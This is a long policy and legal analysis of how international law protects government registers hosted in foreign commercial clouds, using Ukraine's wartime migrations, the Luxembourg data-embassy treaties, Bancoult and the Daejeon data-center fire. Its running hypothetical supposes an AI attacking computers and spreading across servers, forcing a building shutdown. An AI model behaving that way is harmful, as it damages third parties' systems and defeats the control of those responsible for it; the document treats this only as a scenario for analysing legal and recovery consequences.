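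Besides Amazon, the ministry named Microsoft, Oracle and Google as foreign companies that provided cloud services. The Polish government set up separate infrastructure for Ukraine's tax register, and the ministry thanked Janusz Cieszyński, a member of that government, for it. The provider is a state, as in Luxembourg, but the ministry's account doesn't give the terms, so it is unclear whether Poland promised to leave the register alone or simply lent Ukraine servers.

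### What protects the data

The wartime law bars Ukrainian bodies from using data centers in occupied territory, in aggressor or sanctioned states, or in countries that belong to customs or military unions with those states. BRDO, which drafted the bill with the digital ministry, stresses this limit in its summary. The law does not require the host country to promise anything, so a ministry may put a register in any country outside these groups, regardless of what that country's police are allowed to do in a data center.

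The detailed conditions came in December 2022, after most of the migrations that Amazon counted in its first report had begun. Under Resolution 1500, a ministry that wants to move a register abroad must first ask the Security Service of Ukraine, which has ten working days to answer. State secrets and official information have to stay at home. The provider must hold a certificate that its security meets international standards. The ministry and the provider then sign a contract that covers:

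- the ministry's access to its data;
- how the provider protects the data and how quickly it reports cyber incidents;
- continuity of service;
- the return of the data, including backups, and its deletion at the end.

The contract must also cover force majeure and disputes, but the resolution lets the parties decide the terms. The Law on Cloud Services is stricter. It requires the government contracts it covers to be governed by Ukrainian law, with disputes heard in Ukrainian courts. If police in the host country ordered a provider to shut down a data center, the provider would have to weigh that order against its promise of uninterrupted service to a customer in Kyiv.

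Resolution 1500 also makes the ministry responsible for the integrity and confidentiality of any data it sends abroad. If a shutdown damaged a register, Ukrainian officials would have to answer for the loss at home even though they had no say in the decision to shut down.

As a second protection, confidential information in backups abroad must stay encrypted. Only the ministry, the body that administers the register for it, or a "technical administrator" may hold the keys. The last term is ambiguous because the resolution also uses "technical administration" for the service that foreign cloud companies provide. It most likely means a Ukrainian body, since the resolution elsewhere treats the technical administrator as a possible customer of such a company.

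The rule on encrypted storage applies to backups. For a register that runs abroad, the resolution requires encryption when data is in transit and when administrators log in. An ordinary database has to decrypt data to search or change it, so a live register in the cloud is more exposed than an encrypted backup. Encryption also doesn't keep either of them available, because someone can shut down the servers without having the keys.

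Spreading systems across sites and providers protects against that better. Diia's operator uses data centers in different places that belong to different cloud companies, and it buys its internet connections from several telecom operators, so it could keep running if it lost one building or fell out with one provider. Fedorov made the same point more boldly when he thanked Amazon, saying in the Interfax-Ukraine report that "the cloud cannot be destroyed by missiles", though the drones that struck Amazon's data centers in West Asia in March 2026 showed that individual buildings can be. A customer gets the protection he had in mind only if it pays for copies at more than one site and tests them. Resolution 1500 lets each ministry decide how often to make backups.

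Copies kept in Ukraine's diplomatic missions do have diplomatic protection. The wartime law allows ministries to store encrypted backups on separate disks in embassies and other missions abroad. A disk in an embassy safe has stronger legal protection than Estonia's room in Luxembourg, because the host country has no right to enter an embassy in an emergency. The disk can't be used to run a service, and an embassy is unlikely to share its building with an AI company's servers.

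No treaty appears to give the rest of the data inviolability. Resolution 1500 bases foreign hosting on a contract and never mentions an agreement with the host state. Officials are also now planning a data center abroad with diplomatic status, which they would have less reason to want if the present sites already had that status. An agreement with a particular country, perhaps Poland, could still exist unnoticed. Ukraine could also conclude a treaty without rewriting its Law on Cloud Services, because the law lets treaties ratified by parliament override its rules.

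### The attack on the justice ministry's registers

In December 2024 Russia launched a cyberattack on the registers of Ukraine's justice ministry. Yarmolenko and Gusiev, in *The state is reforming cyber defense after a large-scale hack*, call the attack large-scale and effective. The ministry audited the state enterprise that ran the registers, and the attack prompted a reform of Ukraine's cyber defense. United24 Media's *Inside Ukraine's New Digital Defense Strategy to Counter Russian Cyber Onslaught* reports that core registers were back online within a week of such attacks. It is an opinion piece that argues for the reform, so it has an interest in presenting the recovery as fast.

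Moving a register abroad protects it from missiles, but the attack shows that it does not necessarily protect it from an intruder with administrator access to systems in Ukraine. Resolution 1500 does not require copies that nobody can alter or delete, such as Estonia's. It does require ministries to put encrypted backups on separate physical media, which an intruder cannot reach while they are unplugged.

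The attack also matters for the AI problem because it shows how a guest state can come to depend on its foreign copy without warning. In the week after such an attack, a backup abroad might be the only clean version of the register. A host state deciding whether to cut the building's power could not know this unless it asked Ukraine.

### Can the registers stay abroad after the war?

On 11 February 2025 the cabinet adopted Resolution 154, which sets rules on cloud services for government bodies. Fedorov announced that it allowed data to remain in foreign clouds after the war. This is doubtful because two laws restrict it, and a cabinet resolution can't override them. The wartime law gives ministries six months from the end of martial law to bring their systems and backups home. Parliament reworded that deadline in July 2023 but kept it. After that, Article 11 of the Law on Cloud Services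 would again ban keeping registers abroad.

In the ministry's consultation on the draft, Microsoft objected that the draft put pre-war restrictions into effect and that its demand for Ukrainian certification would keep large foreign providers from serving the state once martial law ended. Microsoft warned that it might have to stop supporting most of Ukraine's public sector abruptly on 1 April 2025. In its report on the consultation, the ministry replied that Resolution 1500 and the existing law governed wartime use and would not change, but it postponed the date from which government bodies could buy only from registered providers, from the end of March to the end of December 2025.

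Fedorov may have been thinking more of companies than of registers. The law firm Asters concludes in *New Regulation of Cloud and Data Center Services in Ukraine* that a foreign provider can apply to join the official list under the resolution. A listed foreign company could presumably keep hosting government data that isn't in a protected register. If parliament has amended the two laws since late 2023, the registers could stay abroad too, but the resolution alone could not have allowed that.

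According to Asters, the model contract attached to Resolution 154 lets a government customer claim a penalty of 20% of the value of the defective services if the service fails, with further penalties for delay. The penalty is based on the price of the hosting, not the harm to citizens, so it would be reasonable for a slow website but trivial for a population register that went offline during an election.

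Registration has gone slowly. Lawyers writing for Legal 500 estimated that a provider would need six to twelve months to register, and expected only a few companies to be on the list by the start of 2026. In December 2025 the cabinet postponed the deadline again, to 31 December 2026, according to the American Chamber of Commerce in Ukraine's *Cabinet of Ministers Extended Transitional Period for Public Procurement of Cloud Services*.

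In June 2026 the cabinet also approved a bill to amend the Law on Cloud Services. Sud.ua's *The Cabinet of Ministers approved the draft law* (2026) lists changes to definitions, to the documents that providers must submit and to the essential terms of contracts. The bill would also drop the requirement for a standard contract. Sud.ua's *Cloud services and data centers await new operating rules* reports that the cabinet has since sent it to parliament as bill 15344. Neither report mentions the ban on keeping registers abroad.

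The Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine's draft *Концепція розвитку хмарних послуг в Україні на період 2026–2031 років* (Concept for the Development of Cloud Services in Ukraine for 2026–2031) cites the constant threat of strikes on data centers and proposes a mix of private and public clouds from several providers, with a "sovereign" segment to secure Ukraine's control. Officials would classify information by how much harm its loss, exposure or unavailability would cause, and the class would determine the country in which it may be stored. The draft's approval date is blank. If the cabinet adopts the draft, Ukraine will have to decide which registers it is willing to keep in data centers that someone else can shut down.

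## What protects government data on a foreign commercial cloud when no treaty covers it?

International law gives such data some protection against being read or seized, but very little against someone cutting the power. A government in Ukraine's position has its contract with the provider, its encryption and the ordinary law of the host state. It can also try to invoke two general rules that apply without any special agreement, the inviolability of an embassy's archives and the immunity of a state's property from foreign courts. In the invented case, G has only a contract with P. The question is whether either rule would stop H or P from switching off the building that holds G's population register.

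### Is a population register part of an embassy's archive?

Article 24 of the *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (Centre for International Law, 1961) makes a mission's archives and documents inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be". The last phrase is promising for a cloud customer, because it means the files' protection does not depend on the building's. Eileen Denza explains in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, her introduction for the UN, that the host state may not seize or inspect these files even outside the embassy, or let anybody use them in court. In her longer commentary, she argues that the article must also cover cyberspace and computer storage, since otherwise it could not keep modern records confidential.

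The phrase "of the mission" left Estonia unsure whether the convention covered its servers. Article 3 lists a mission's functions: representing its state, protecting the interests of that state and its citizens in the host country, negotiating, reporting home and promoting friendly relations. Shrivastava and Lakra argue in *Diplomatic Law Reimagined?* that storing data performs none of these functions, however important the data is to the state that owns it.

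G would have an answer, though a weak one. The list in Article 3 begins with "inter alia", so it is incomplete, and the same article lets embassies do consular work. Embassy staff who issue passports have to look people up in the population register, and the extracts they save are surely embassy documents. But it doesn't follow that the whole register is an embassy document, since the interior ministry created it, updates it and would keep it if the embassy closed.

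G also cannot solve the problem by declaring the server room an annex of its embassy. Under Article 12, a state needs the host's express consent to open mission offices outside the town where its embassy is. Even in the same town, H could deny that a server room serves the purposes of the mission. To be safe, G would have to ask H to recognise the room, which would mean negotiating the kind of agreement it lacks.

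### The leaked cable in *Bancoult*

A British case shows how a court might read "of the mission". In the early 1970s, Britain removed the inhabitants of the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean. In 2010 it created a marine reserve there and announced a ban on commercial fishing. The chair of the Chagos Refugees Group went to court, claiming that officials really wanted to make it impractical for the islanders to return. His main evidence was a May 2009 cable from the US embassy in London reporting a meeting with British officials. WikiLeaks had obtained the cable and newspapers had published it. The British government replied that the cable belonged to the embassy's archive, so no British court could use it.

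In *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018), the UK Supreme Court ruled against the government on this point. Lord Mance, with whom three of the other judges agreed, accepted a broad view of where an archive can be. He approved a passage by the international lawyer Rosalyn Higgins, who took "wherever they may be" to include archives that a state stores in a building other than its embassy. Copies of archive documents are also inviolable. But the embassy had sent this cable to the State Department in Washington and to other addressees without restricting its use, and the leak had probably come from one of them. The copy there was in the US government's custody and was not part of the London embassy's archive. Publication had also destroyed any inviolability the cable still had.

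According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, Lord Sumption concluded in his own judgment that a document belongs to the embassy's archive when the embassy's staff control it, "as opposed to other agents of the sending state". They may control it directly, or through the terms on which they passed it to another government body. The document's origin and subject make no difference.

The judgment weakens G's case. The cable was a diplomat's report on a diplomatic meeting, yet it fell outside Article 24 once it was in a ministry's files. A population register begins in a ministry and stays under its control, so the argument for protecting it is weaker. The judgment comes from one national court, and courts elsewhere need not follow it. It also concerned evidence, and the parties had no reason to discuss a ministry's database in another country. But its reasoning depends on the same three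 words that cause the trouble for G.

If origin and contents don't matter, as under Lord Sumption's test, G could also try to protect the register by giving a copy to its embassy in H and having embassy staff run the cloud account and hold the keys. That copy would have a fair claim to be an embassy archive, even on P's servers. H could object that the arrangement was a device to extend diplomatic protection to data unrelated to diplomacy. The plan also requires G to have an embassy in H, and a ministry is more likely to choose a cloud region for its price and distance than for the presence of an embassy.

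### Would a power cut violate an archive?

If a court did accept the register as an archive, it would then have to decide whether H violates an archive by making it unavailable. The judges in *Bancoult* relied on a 1988 case about the International Tin Council, an organization whose internal documents had reached outsiders. Lord Bridge held there that the purpose of inviolability is to protect the privacy of diplomatic communications. A power cut reveals nothing, so on that view H could switch off the building without doing the harm the rule exists to prevent.

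The lawyer F. A. Mann thought that the Tin Council ruling went too far. He held that inviolability means only freedom from official interference, so courts could use leaked documents if the host state had played no part in the leak. The Court of Appeal adopted his view in *Bancoult*, but the Supreme Court rejected it. Mann's view would have helped G, because an order from H's government to cut the power is an official interference. According to Denza's commentary, the drafters chose the word "inviolable" to mean both that the host must abstain from any interference and that it must protect the archive from other people. If she is right, a deliberate shutdown of G's servers looks like a breach. It is less clear whether a shutdown aimed at someone else's servers is a breach if G's lose power as a side effect.

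The protection may also give way in an emergency. In *Rex v Rose* (1946), a Canadian court convicted a man of passing secrets to the Soviet embassy, based on papers that a defector had taken from it. The man claimed that the papers were immune, but the judge held that any immunity gave way to the state's right of self-preservation. A precedent from 1718 involved a Spanish ambassador to France who plotted to kidnap the country's regent. Lord Mance called *Rose* controversial and said that neither of its grounds applied to the Chagos cable, but he left room for "extraordinary circumstances" of that kind. H might cite these cases if an AI threatened H's security. In both cases, however, the embassy or its ambassador had taken part in the wrongdoing, while G has nothing to do with the AI.

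### The Red Cross agreement

One treaty extends inviolability to commercial data centers. Luxembourg signed it on 1 June 2022 with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which protects and assists people affected by armed conflict, and it took effect in September 2023. The ICRC is not a state but began in 1863 as a private association under Swiss law. However, treaties give it its mandate, and more than 110 countries grant it privileges like those of the United Nations. The fullest account is Raab-Gray and Marelli's *Inviolability in the digital era* (2025). One is a legal counsel at the ICRC and the other heads its data protection office, so both have a professional interest in reading inviolability broadly.

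The drafters took some definitions from the Estonian agreement but changed the one that matters here. Estonia's protected room has to be space that Luxembourg provides. The ICRC's can also be part of a building that it rents directly from a local company. Under the agreement:

- the ICRC's data and equipment are inviolable archives wherever they are, including when a company holds them for it;
- Luxembourg may not interfere with them by executive, judicial or "any other action", including by cyber means;
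- officials may not enter the ICRC's part of a data center without its approval, which Luxembourg may presume in a fire or similar emergency;
- data in transit is free from interference and interception;
- nobody can force the staff of a service provider to disclose what they learned while working for the ICRC.

The presumed approval uses almost the same words as the Estonian clause. Raab-Gray and Marelli explain that it exists because a fire could destroy servers that hold many people's data, and ICRC staff might not be there to notice. That supports the view that the drafters were thinking of physical danger in the building. It also suggests they wanted to help the other tenants, since the article refers to everybody whose data the servers hold. The ICRC's ordinary offices have no such exception.

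Luxembourg's duty to take "all appropriate measures" against intrusion and damage applies only where it provides the room, because the authorities may be unable to give a private company's building the same protection. Luxembourg also has to tell the ICRC without undue delay when it learns that a cyber operation is affecting, or about to affect, the ICRC's systems, even if the ICRC is not the target. If Luxembourg learned that an AI had spread from a neighbouring rack to the ICRC's servers, it would have to warn the ICRC. The Estonian treaty contains no similar duty. The ICRC's version leaves the procedure to a later agreement and covers attacks, not shutdowns.

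None of this binds H or benefits G, since the agreement creates duties only between Luxembourg and the ICRC. G can still borrow the interpretation of general law behind it. Under that interpretation, a separate, clearly identified part of a data center could count as an organization's premises if the organization rents dedicated servers there. If a provider processes the organization's data on machines shared with other customers, no part of the building becomes its premises. The data would be an archive in both cases. No state or organization has explicitly endorsed treating data centers as premises.

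For G, the distinction would affect which shutdown steps H could take. A locked cage of dedicated servers might keep H's police out if H accepted it as G's premises. On shared machines, G would have no separate room to protect, so the police could go up to the rack, but they would still have to leave the archive alone. That may be hard if G's register and the AI company's files are on the same disks, because an officer who takes the company's disks takes G's data too.

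The analogy between the ICRC and a government is imperfect, however, because the protected archives differ. Agreements protecting international organizations normally define the archive as everything the organization owns or holds, while Article 24 covers only the files of a state's embassies. G's interior ministry therefore gets less protection from the general rule than a small UN agency would, even though the rule for organizations derives from the one for embassies. Raab-Gray and Marelli explain that organizations need more help because they have no territory, whereas states can choose to process data on their own territory and protect it there.

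### Who controls data in a cloud?

Putting data in a commercial cloud hands it to another party, which could end the protection even of files that start out as archives. In a 2022 article on the hacking of international organizations, the international lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias proposed a test based on control. Under their test, data belongs to an organization's archive if the organization controls it, for example by being able to access, modify, delete or transfer it. The protection ends if the organization shares the data and gives up control, a point for which they cite Lord Sumption's judgment in *Bancoult*.

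Raab-Gray and Marelli adopt the test and emphasise that control doesn't have to be exclusive. An Amazon engineer may be able to reach the servers, but the data remains an archive as long as the customer can also manage it. They cite the case that followed the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice held that Iran continued to violate the embassy's archives while militants had the documents, so the archives must have kept their status even though the US no longer held them. The analogy is weak because the militants took the papers by force, whereas a cloud customer hands over its data voluntarily. Their better argument is that cloud contracts usually contain confidentiality clauses. A customer that forbids the provider to share its data has not given up control of it, unlike the US embassy in London, which attached no such conditions to its cable.

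Ukraine would easily pass this test. Its rules require contracts that secure the ministry's access to its data and the data's return, and Ukrainian bodies keep the encryption keys for confidential backups. G would also pass if it had a similar contract. But Lord Sumption's test depends on which part of the state controls the document. Both tests use the word "control", but they give different results for the kind of data that governments put in foreign clouds.

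| Where the register is | Can its owner still access, change, delete or transfer it? (Buchan and Tsagourias) | Do the embassy's staff control it? (Lord Sumption) |
|---|---|---|
| On an encrypted disk in G's embassy | Yes | Yes |
| In a cloud account that the embassy runs | Yes | Probably |
| In a cloud account that G's interior ministry runs | Yes | No |
| With a foreign agency that received a copy without conditions | No | No |

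Most of Ukraine's data abroad falls in the table's third row. Its protection depends on whether a state's archives get the same generous treatment that lawyers give an organization's archives. No court seems to have decided that.

Read literally, the test would also end the register's protection at the moment H interfered with it, because G can't access, change, delete or transfer anything while the power is off. Buchan and Tsagourias surely didn't intend this. A court would have to ask who controlled the data before the interruption.

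### What the Tallinn Manual says about electronic archives

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), edited by the law professor Michael Schmitt, is the best-known attempt to work out how existing international law applies to cyber operations. Experts wrote it in their own names, so it binds no government. They agreed that an embassy's archives include both its files and the devices that store them. Shrivastava and Lakra give computers and pen drives inside the embassy as examples.

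According to Raab-Gray and Marelli, the manual treats archives as free from seizure, cyber espionage, enforcement, judicial action and any other interference by a state. The experts add that the purpose is to ensure confidentiality. The first statement favours G and the second favours H, so the manual does little more than the courts did to settle the question of the power cut. The experts did not all agree on which kinds of digital interference the rule prohibits, and Raab-Gray and Marelli cite the majority's opinion.

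The manual also requires the host state to take steps to prevent or stop cyber operations that target an embassy's systems. H would have a duty to act against the AI in P's building if it were attacking G's embassy, but in the invented case it is attacking X. The experts thought that neither the host nor other countries may intercept an embassy's electronic communications in transit.

The manual covers only private clouds, in which the provider reserves the infrastructure for one customer. It leaves open whether archives are protected in a public cloud, where customers share machines. Raab-Gray and Marelli conclude that archives keep their protection in a cloud, drawing on other sources that include 2018 guidelines by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, and the report on Estonia's trial with Microsoft. But the Estonian report is weak evidence of what states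 in general accept as law, because the government wrote it with the company selling the service.

The experts also considered it an abuse of an embassy's functions to, for example, send spyware into the host state's systems. If G itself ran an AI that attacked other countries from a protected server, its claim to protection would be much weaker than in the invented case.

### State immunity

The second general rule covers the property of the whole state, not only that of its embassies. One state's courts may not normally judge another state or seize its property. The fullest written version is the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property* (2004), which is still not in force. It needs 30 ratifications or accessions, and the Dutch Treaty Database's page on the convention lists 25, most recently by the Netherlands in April 2025.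 Estonia signed in 2006 but hasn't ratified, and neither Luxembourg nor Ukraine appears on the list. A government in Ukraine's position would have to rely on customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. The convention's preamble describes state immunity as a generally accepted principle of that law, so courts often look to the text anyway.

The convention protects a population register well against creditors. Before a judgment, a court may not attach a state's property unless the state has agreed or has set the property aside to pay the claim. After a judgment, a court may also take property that the state uses for commercial purposes, but a population register isn't commercial. Article 21 confirms this by listing property that a court may not treat as commercial, including a state's archives if they are not for sale. If P sued G over an unpaid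 hosting bill, G probably couldn't claim immunity from the lawsuit, because buying services is a commercial transaction. But P still couldn't have the register seized to pay the debt.

These rules protect the state's own property, but the machines in a commercial cloud belong to someone else. If P went bankrupt, its creditors would claim the servers as P's property. Article 13 also denies a state immunity in proceedings over its rights in a bankrupt's estate or in the assets of a company that is closing down, so G would have to ask the bankruptcy court for its data back like any other customer. Estonia avoids this problem in Luxembourg because it owns its equipment there and the treaty gives that equipment immunity.

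Immunity does little to prevent a shutdown because it is a rule about courts. Article 1 limits the convention to "the jurisdiction of the courts of another State", and Article 2 defines a court as any body that exercises judicial functions. A minister, telecom regulator or police commander who orders the power off isn't exercising judicial functions, and neither is P if it cuts the power without an order. When the General Assembly adopted the convention, it recorded its understanding that the text doesn't cover criminal proceedings. If an AI breaks into computers, a criminal investigation is likely, so the police might take P's servers as evidence under powers that the convention doesn't regulate. G would then have to argue from customary law that its data was immune.

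Raab-Gray and Marelli make the same distinction, that immunity requires some link to legal proceedings and inviolability does not. Estonia's treaty contains both.

State immunity could help G if X, or a company that the AI has attacked, asks a court in H to order P to close the whole building. Under Article 6, a case counts as one against a foreign state, even if that state is not named as a party, when it "in effect seeks to affect" the state's property, rights, interests or activities. G could argue that an order to cut the power would do that. The applicant would reply that it was seeking to stop the AI and that G's loss was incidental. The reply seems strong, but the court would still have to address the point, because Article 6 also requires courts to consider immunity on their own initiative. A careful judge might then order P to isolate only the AI company's servers. H's government,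 however, could shut down the whole building by decree without considering immunity.

### The dispute over the CLOUD Act

A third government may have some legal authority over the data if P's head office is in another country. The US CLOUD Act covers data that American companies store abroad, but it doesn't give US authorities direct or automatic access to the servers, as Sky News Arabia explains. They have to make a legally valid request to the provider, which can challenge some requests in court.

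European governments are trying to keep sensitive data out of the act's reach. The European Commission has proposed four levels of safeguards for public bodies, depending on how sensitive their data is. The lowest requires storage and processing inside the EU, and the highest adds strict conditions on who owns and controls the provider. On 23 November 2026 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told American diplomats in a cable to defend the act to foreign governments before 19 December, according to a Hindustan Times report based on Reuters. The cable listed the EU proposal and France's SecNumCloud certificate as policies that could cost American companies government contracts, and it cited worries in Malaysia as evidence that the concern had spread beyond Europe. The diplomats were to stress that the Justice Department and the courts supervise requests.

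The dispute suggests that governments don't trust the general rules to protect their data. If France were confident that immunity and inviolability protected a ministry's files held by a cloud provider, it would have less reason to care whether the provider was American. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the European rules also cover data that no immunity protects, and governments may want to exclude American firms to support their own cloud industries. In his cable, Rubio answers the Europeans by pointing to oversight within the American system. As far as reports on the cable show, he doesn't offer an exemption for foreign governments' records.

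Raab-Gray and Marelli give practical reasons for the mistrust. The official who requests the data may not know that it has special status. Some laws let the authorities forbid the provider to tell its customer about the request, so the customer cannot object. Even a customer that finds out may have few grounds for a challenge. For this reason, Luxembourg promised the ICRC that any agreement it makes with another country on handing over data in criminal cases will exclude the ICRC's data. When Raab-Gray and Marelli wrote, the United States had signed such agreements with Britain and Australia. G has no similar promise from H.

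For backups, encryption is a better defence here than law. If G alone has the keys, a provider that obeys an American request can hand over only unreadable files.

The CLOUD Act covers access to data, not switching off servers, but it rests on a state's authority over its own companies, which could support other kinds of order. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined how far that authority might extend, using public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, which the study uses as a rough measure of computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, they operated 27% of the projects and 56% by value. These are first estimates. The researchers found no named operator for 53%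 of the projects, and planned projects aren't always built.

Richardson and colleagues were interested in these companies because governments could enforce AI rules abroad by having them keep records, check what customers do or cut customers off. For G, the numbers mean that the operator of a large foreign data center, especially one built for AI, has a good chance of having to follow orders from Washington as well as from the country where the center stands. G's register would keep running if the company's home government ordered it to suspend one AI customer's account, but not if that government ordered the whole site closed. G's contract with P would give G no standing with the government that issued the order.

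## What does a government lose when the data center holding its data is shut down?

A government may lose nothing noticeable, a few hours of service, or a register it can never rebuild. The loss depends on whether the building holds a backup or a live service, whether another copy exists and how old it is, how quickly a second site can take over, and whether the disks survive. In the invented case, suppose provider P cuts power to its whole building to stop the AI, while guest state G's population register is on other servers inside.

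### Recovery time and recovery point

Disaster planners measure the loss in two ways. Recovery time is how long a service stays down. Recovery point is the latest moment to which the owner can restore the data, and anything entered after that is lost. If a register stops at noon, the newest copy elsewhere dates from 11:45 and service resumes at 18:00, the recovery time is six hours, and the entries made in the 15 minutes before noon are lost.

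Limiting data loss doesn't guarantee a quick reopening, or vice versa. A ministry that copies every change in its register abroad within seconds, and has no servers there to run it, would lose almost no entries but might need weeks to reopen. A ministry with servers ready abroad and a week-old copy could reopen within the hour, but a week of births and deaths would be missing.

South Korea drew up targets for both measures after a fire in a government data center in 2025. They appear in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a paper by the country's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회).

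| Kind of system | Example | Service back within | Data missing | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core state systems | Resident register | 1 hour | None | Two centers run the service at once |
| Essential public services | Disease control | 3 to 12 hours | A few minutes | Standby servers elsewhere take over |
| Important office systems | Budget and accounts | 1 to 5 days | A few minutes | Copied data, restarted on other servers |
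| Everything else | Ministry websites | No target | No target | Backups stored elsewhere |

These are draft targets, and some of the people the committee consulted doubted them. One expert said a ministry could not meet the slower targets if it first had to buy new servers through government procurement. The national health insurer said its standby system takes 1.5 hours on average to start, and that it allows four weeks or more for anything it has to rebuild from stored backups. Recovery times are also guesses until somebody tests them. The state company that runs South Korea's nuclear plants aims to switch to its standby center within four hours, and it tests this by blacking out its own headquarters in unannounced drills.

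Distance makes the top row hard to achieve abroad. South Korea's interior ministry told the committee that recovery time approaches zero when the second center is within 50 kilometres of the first. To guarantee identical copies, the first site must wait for the second to confirm each entry, and the wait grows with distance. Tallinn is some 1,600 kilometres from Luxembourg, so each confirmation would take at least 16 milliseconds. That delay is trivial for one entry but adds up over thousands made one after another. The Tony Blair Institute therefore suggests that governments start with nearby partners for live services and keep distant sites for backups. But a nearby site is more likely to suffer the same flood or war.

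### A 72-hour power cut

Suppose P cuts the power at noon on Monday and restores it at noon on Thursday. Hospitals, banks and officials look people up in G's register 5,000 times an hour, day and night, and clerks record 40 changes an hour, such as births, deaths and new addresses. These numbers are invented, as are the copying and switching times in the table.

| What P's building holds | Service lost | Entries lost |
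|---|---|---|
| A backup, while the original works at home | None | None, but G has no foreign reserve for 72 hours |
| The live register, copied every 15 minutes to a site that takes over in 6 hours | 6 hours (30,000 lookups) | Up to 15 minutes (10 changes) |
| The live register, with a backup made elsewhere each midnight that takes 24 hours to start | 24 hours (120,000 lookups) | 12 hours (480 changes) |
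| The only surviving copy, in live use | 72 hours (360,000 lookups) | None if the disks survive, everything if they don't |

In the first row, the harm is the risk that G's original is destroyed while the backup is offline, not an interruption in service. If the original has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any given year, the chance during the 72-hour shutdown is about 1 in 12,000. If G is at war and the chance is 10% a month, it rises to 1 in 100. A shutdown that would be nearly harmless to G in peacetime could therefore be reckless if G is being bombed.

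In the second row, G loses only ten changes, but it wouldn't know which ten. A dead person might go on receiving a pension, or parents might hold a birth certificate for a child who isn't in the register. The missing entries are still on P's disks, so G could add them on Thursday if the disks survive. It would have to merge them with everything clerks had recorded at the second site since Monday evening. If somebody switched the old register back on instead, G would have two versions, each missing some of the other's entries.

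In the third row, G must either rebuild from the midnight backup or wait for P and lose no entries. If P restores the power on Tuesday morning, the rebuild was wasted effort, and if P keeps it off until Thursday, rebuilding saves 48 hours. G can only choose sensibly if P tells it roughly how long the shutdown will last. Warning before the shutdown would help even more. With 15 minutes' notice, G could make a last copy and lose no entries, and with six hours' notice, it could start the second site first and lose no service either.

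The loss also depends on how the AI is stopped. Cutting only the building's network affects G's users as much as cutting the power, because they can't reach the register in either case. If the police seize the disks, G can't restore the register until the investigation ends, unless it has another copy. If somebody destroys the site, G loses everything recorded since its newest copy elsewhere was made.

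### The fire in Daejeon

The closest real parallel to P's power cut happened in Daejeon, South Korea, at a data center that the National Information Resources Service runs for the government. On the evening of 26 September 2025, a battery caught fire while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries from a server room to the basement to keep a battery fire away from the servers. According to state auditors' findings reported by 김 (Kim) in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*, the workers had switched off only one of the eight breakers on the battery racks.

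Staff cut the power to the burning room nearly three hours later, and between 02:50 and 06:20 they shut down every system in the building. The fire directly damaged 96 of the 647 systems that officials knew of at the time. Staff switched off the other 551 to keep the fire from spreading, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems*. So about 85% of the systems went down because people decided to switch them off, as would happen to G's register.

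Those systems stayed off after the fire was out. Firefighters finished at 18:00 on 27 September. Engineers then repaired the air conditioning, started the network and security equipment, and began restarting systems at 20:00 the next day. A neighbouring server room had no power until 11 October because it was full of dust from the fire. On 9 October, 27.2% of the systems were working, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. Several hundred systems that the fire had not directly damaged were still off after 13 days.

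Full recovery took 95 days. Of the 58 systems that auditors said needed to come back first, 12 took at least three weeks and 10 took at least four. According to the committee's interviews, recovery was slow because many systems had no second site, so staff had to restore backups by hand and wait for new equipment. The cabinet approved 130.3 billion won (about $97 million) for that equipment on 21 October, almost four weeks after the fire.

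The center was poorly prepared. Only 54 of its 709 systems had a disaster recovery system, and staff used seven of these in the recovery. None of the 96 destroyed systems had one, according to figures from a lawmaker's office reported in The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. Kim reports that 237 of 690 backup facilities were in the same room as the originals, and that for some systems the fire destroyed both.

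The center's director said in October that there had been no significant data loss except for the G-Drive, an online storage service for civil servants, though data from the day of the fire would be hard to recover, according to The Asia Business Daily's *All Top-Priority Systems Fully Restored*. The Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery* reports that the G-Drive held 858 terabytes of officials' work files and had no backup. The auditors found that some originals and backups burned together, so the director's claim of no other significant loss is hard to accept without knowing what those systems held.

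The fire came just before Chuseok, one of the country's main holidays. It disrupted postal deliveries, mobile identity cards, the main portal for public services and the site where families book cremations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. Some agencies found substitutes. The disease control agency took urgent reports through a telephone hotline and had online forms for the rest within a day. Its temporary case counts later matched the restored records closely. Hospitals can report a case of measles by telephone because they know about the patient, but they can't replace a population register this way, since they would need the register to look up who the patient is.

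The center estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won ($44.4 million). The auditors put it at 351.1 billion won, nearly six times as much, because they included the cost to society (*Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire*, The Korea Times, 2026). A provider deciding whether to shut down a data center would overlook most of the harm if it counted only ruined equipment, and a power cut that ruined no equipment could still be expensive.

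The auditors found that, before the fire, an official had refused a fire safety inspection because the server rooms were a security zone. They also found that, once the fire had started, the center asked firefighters not to spray water on the equipment for fear of damaging it. The staff were trying to protect the government's systems, but they left the fire risk unexamined and made the fire harder to fight.

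The parallel with P's building is imperfect. A planned power cut causes no smoke or fire damage, so P could restart much sooner than the Daejeon center did. But South Korea's government owned the systems, ran the center and could approve its own emergency funding. G would depend on a foreign company to restore its register, and the company would have other customers demanding the same thing.

South Korea now plans to restore its 76 most important systems within an hour of a disaster by running them in two centers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*. The resident register is among 13 core systems due to have disaster recovery by mid-2027.

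### The strikes in the Gulf

The 2026 drone attacks on commercial data centers in the Gulf are a less useful guide to recovery, because public descriptions focus on the disruption. The Tony Blair Institute mentions in one sentence that drones and other munitions caused "significant damage and disruption" at data centers across the Middle East. That sentence doesn't include the customers' names or how long they were offline, so it can't be used to estimate recovery times for government registers.

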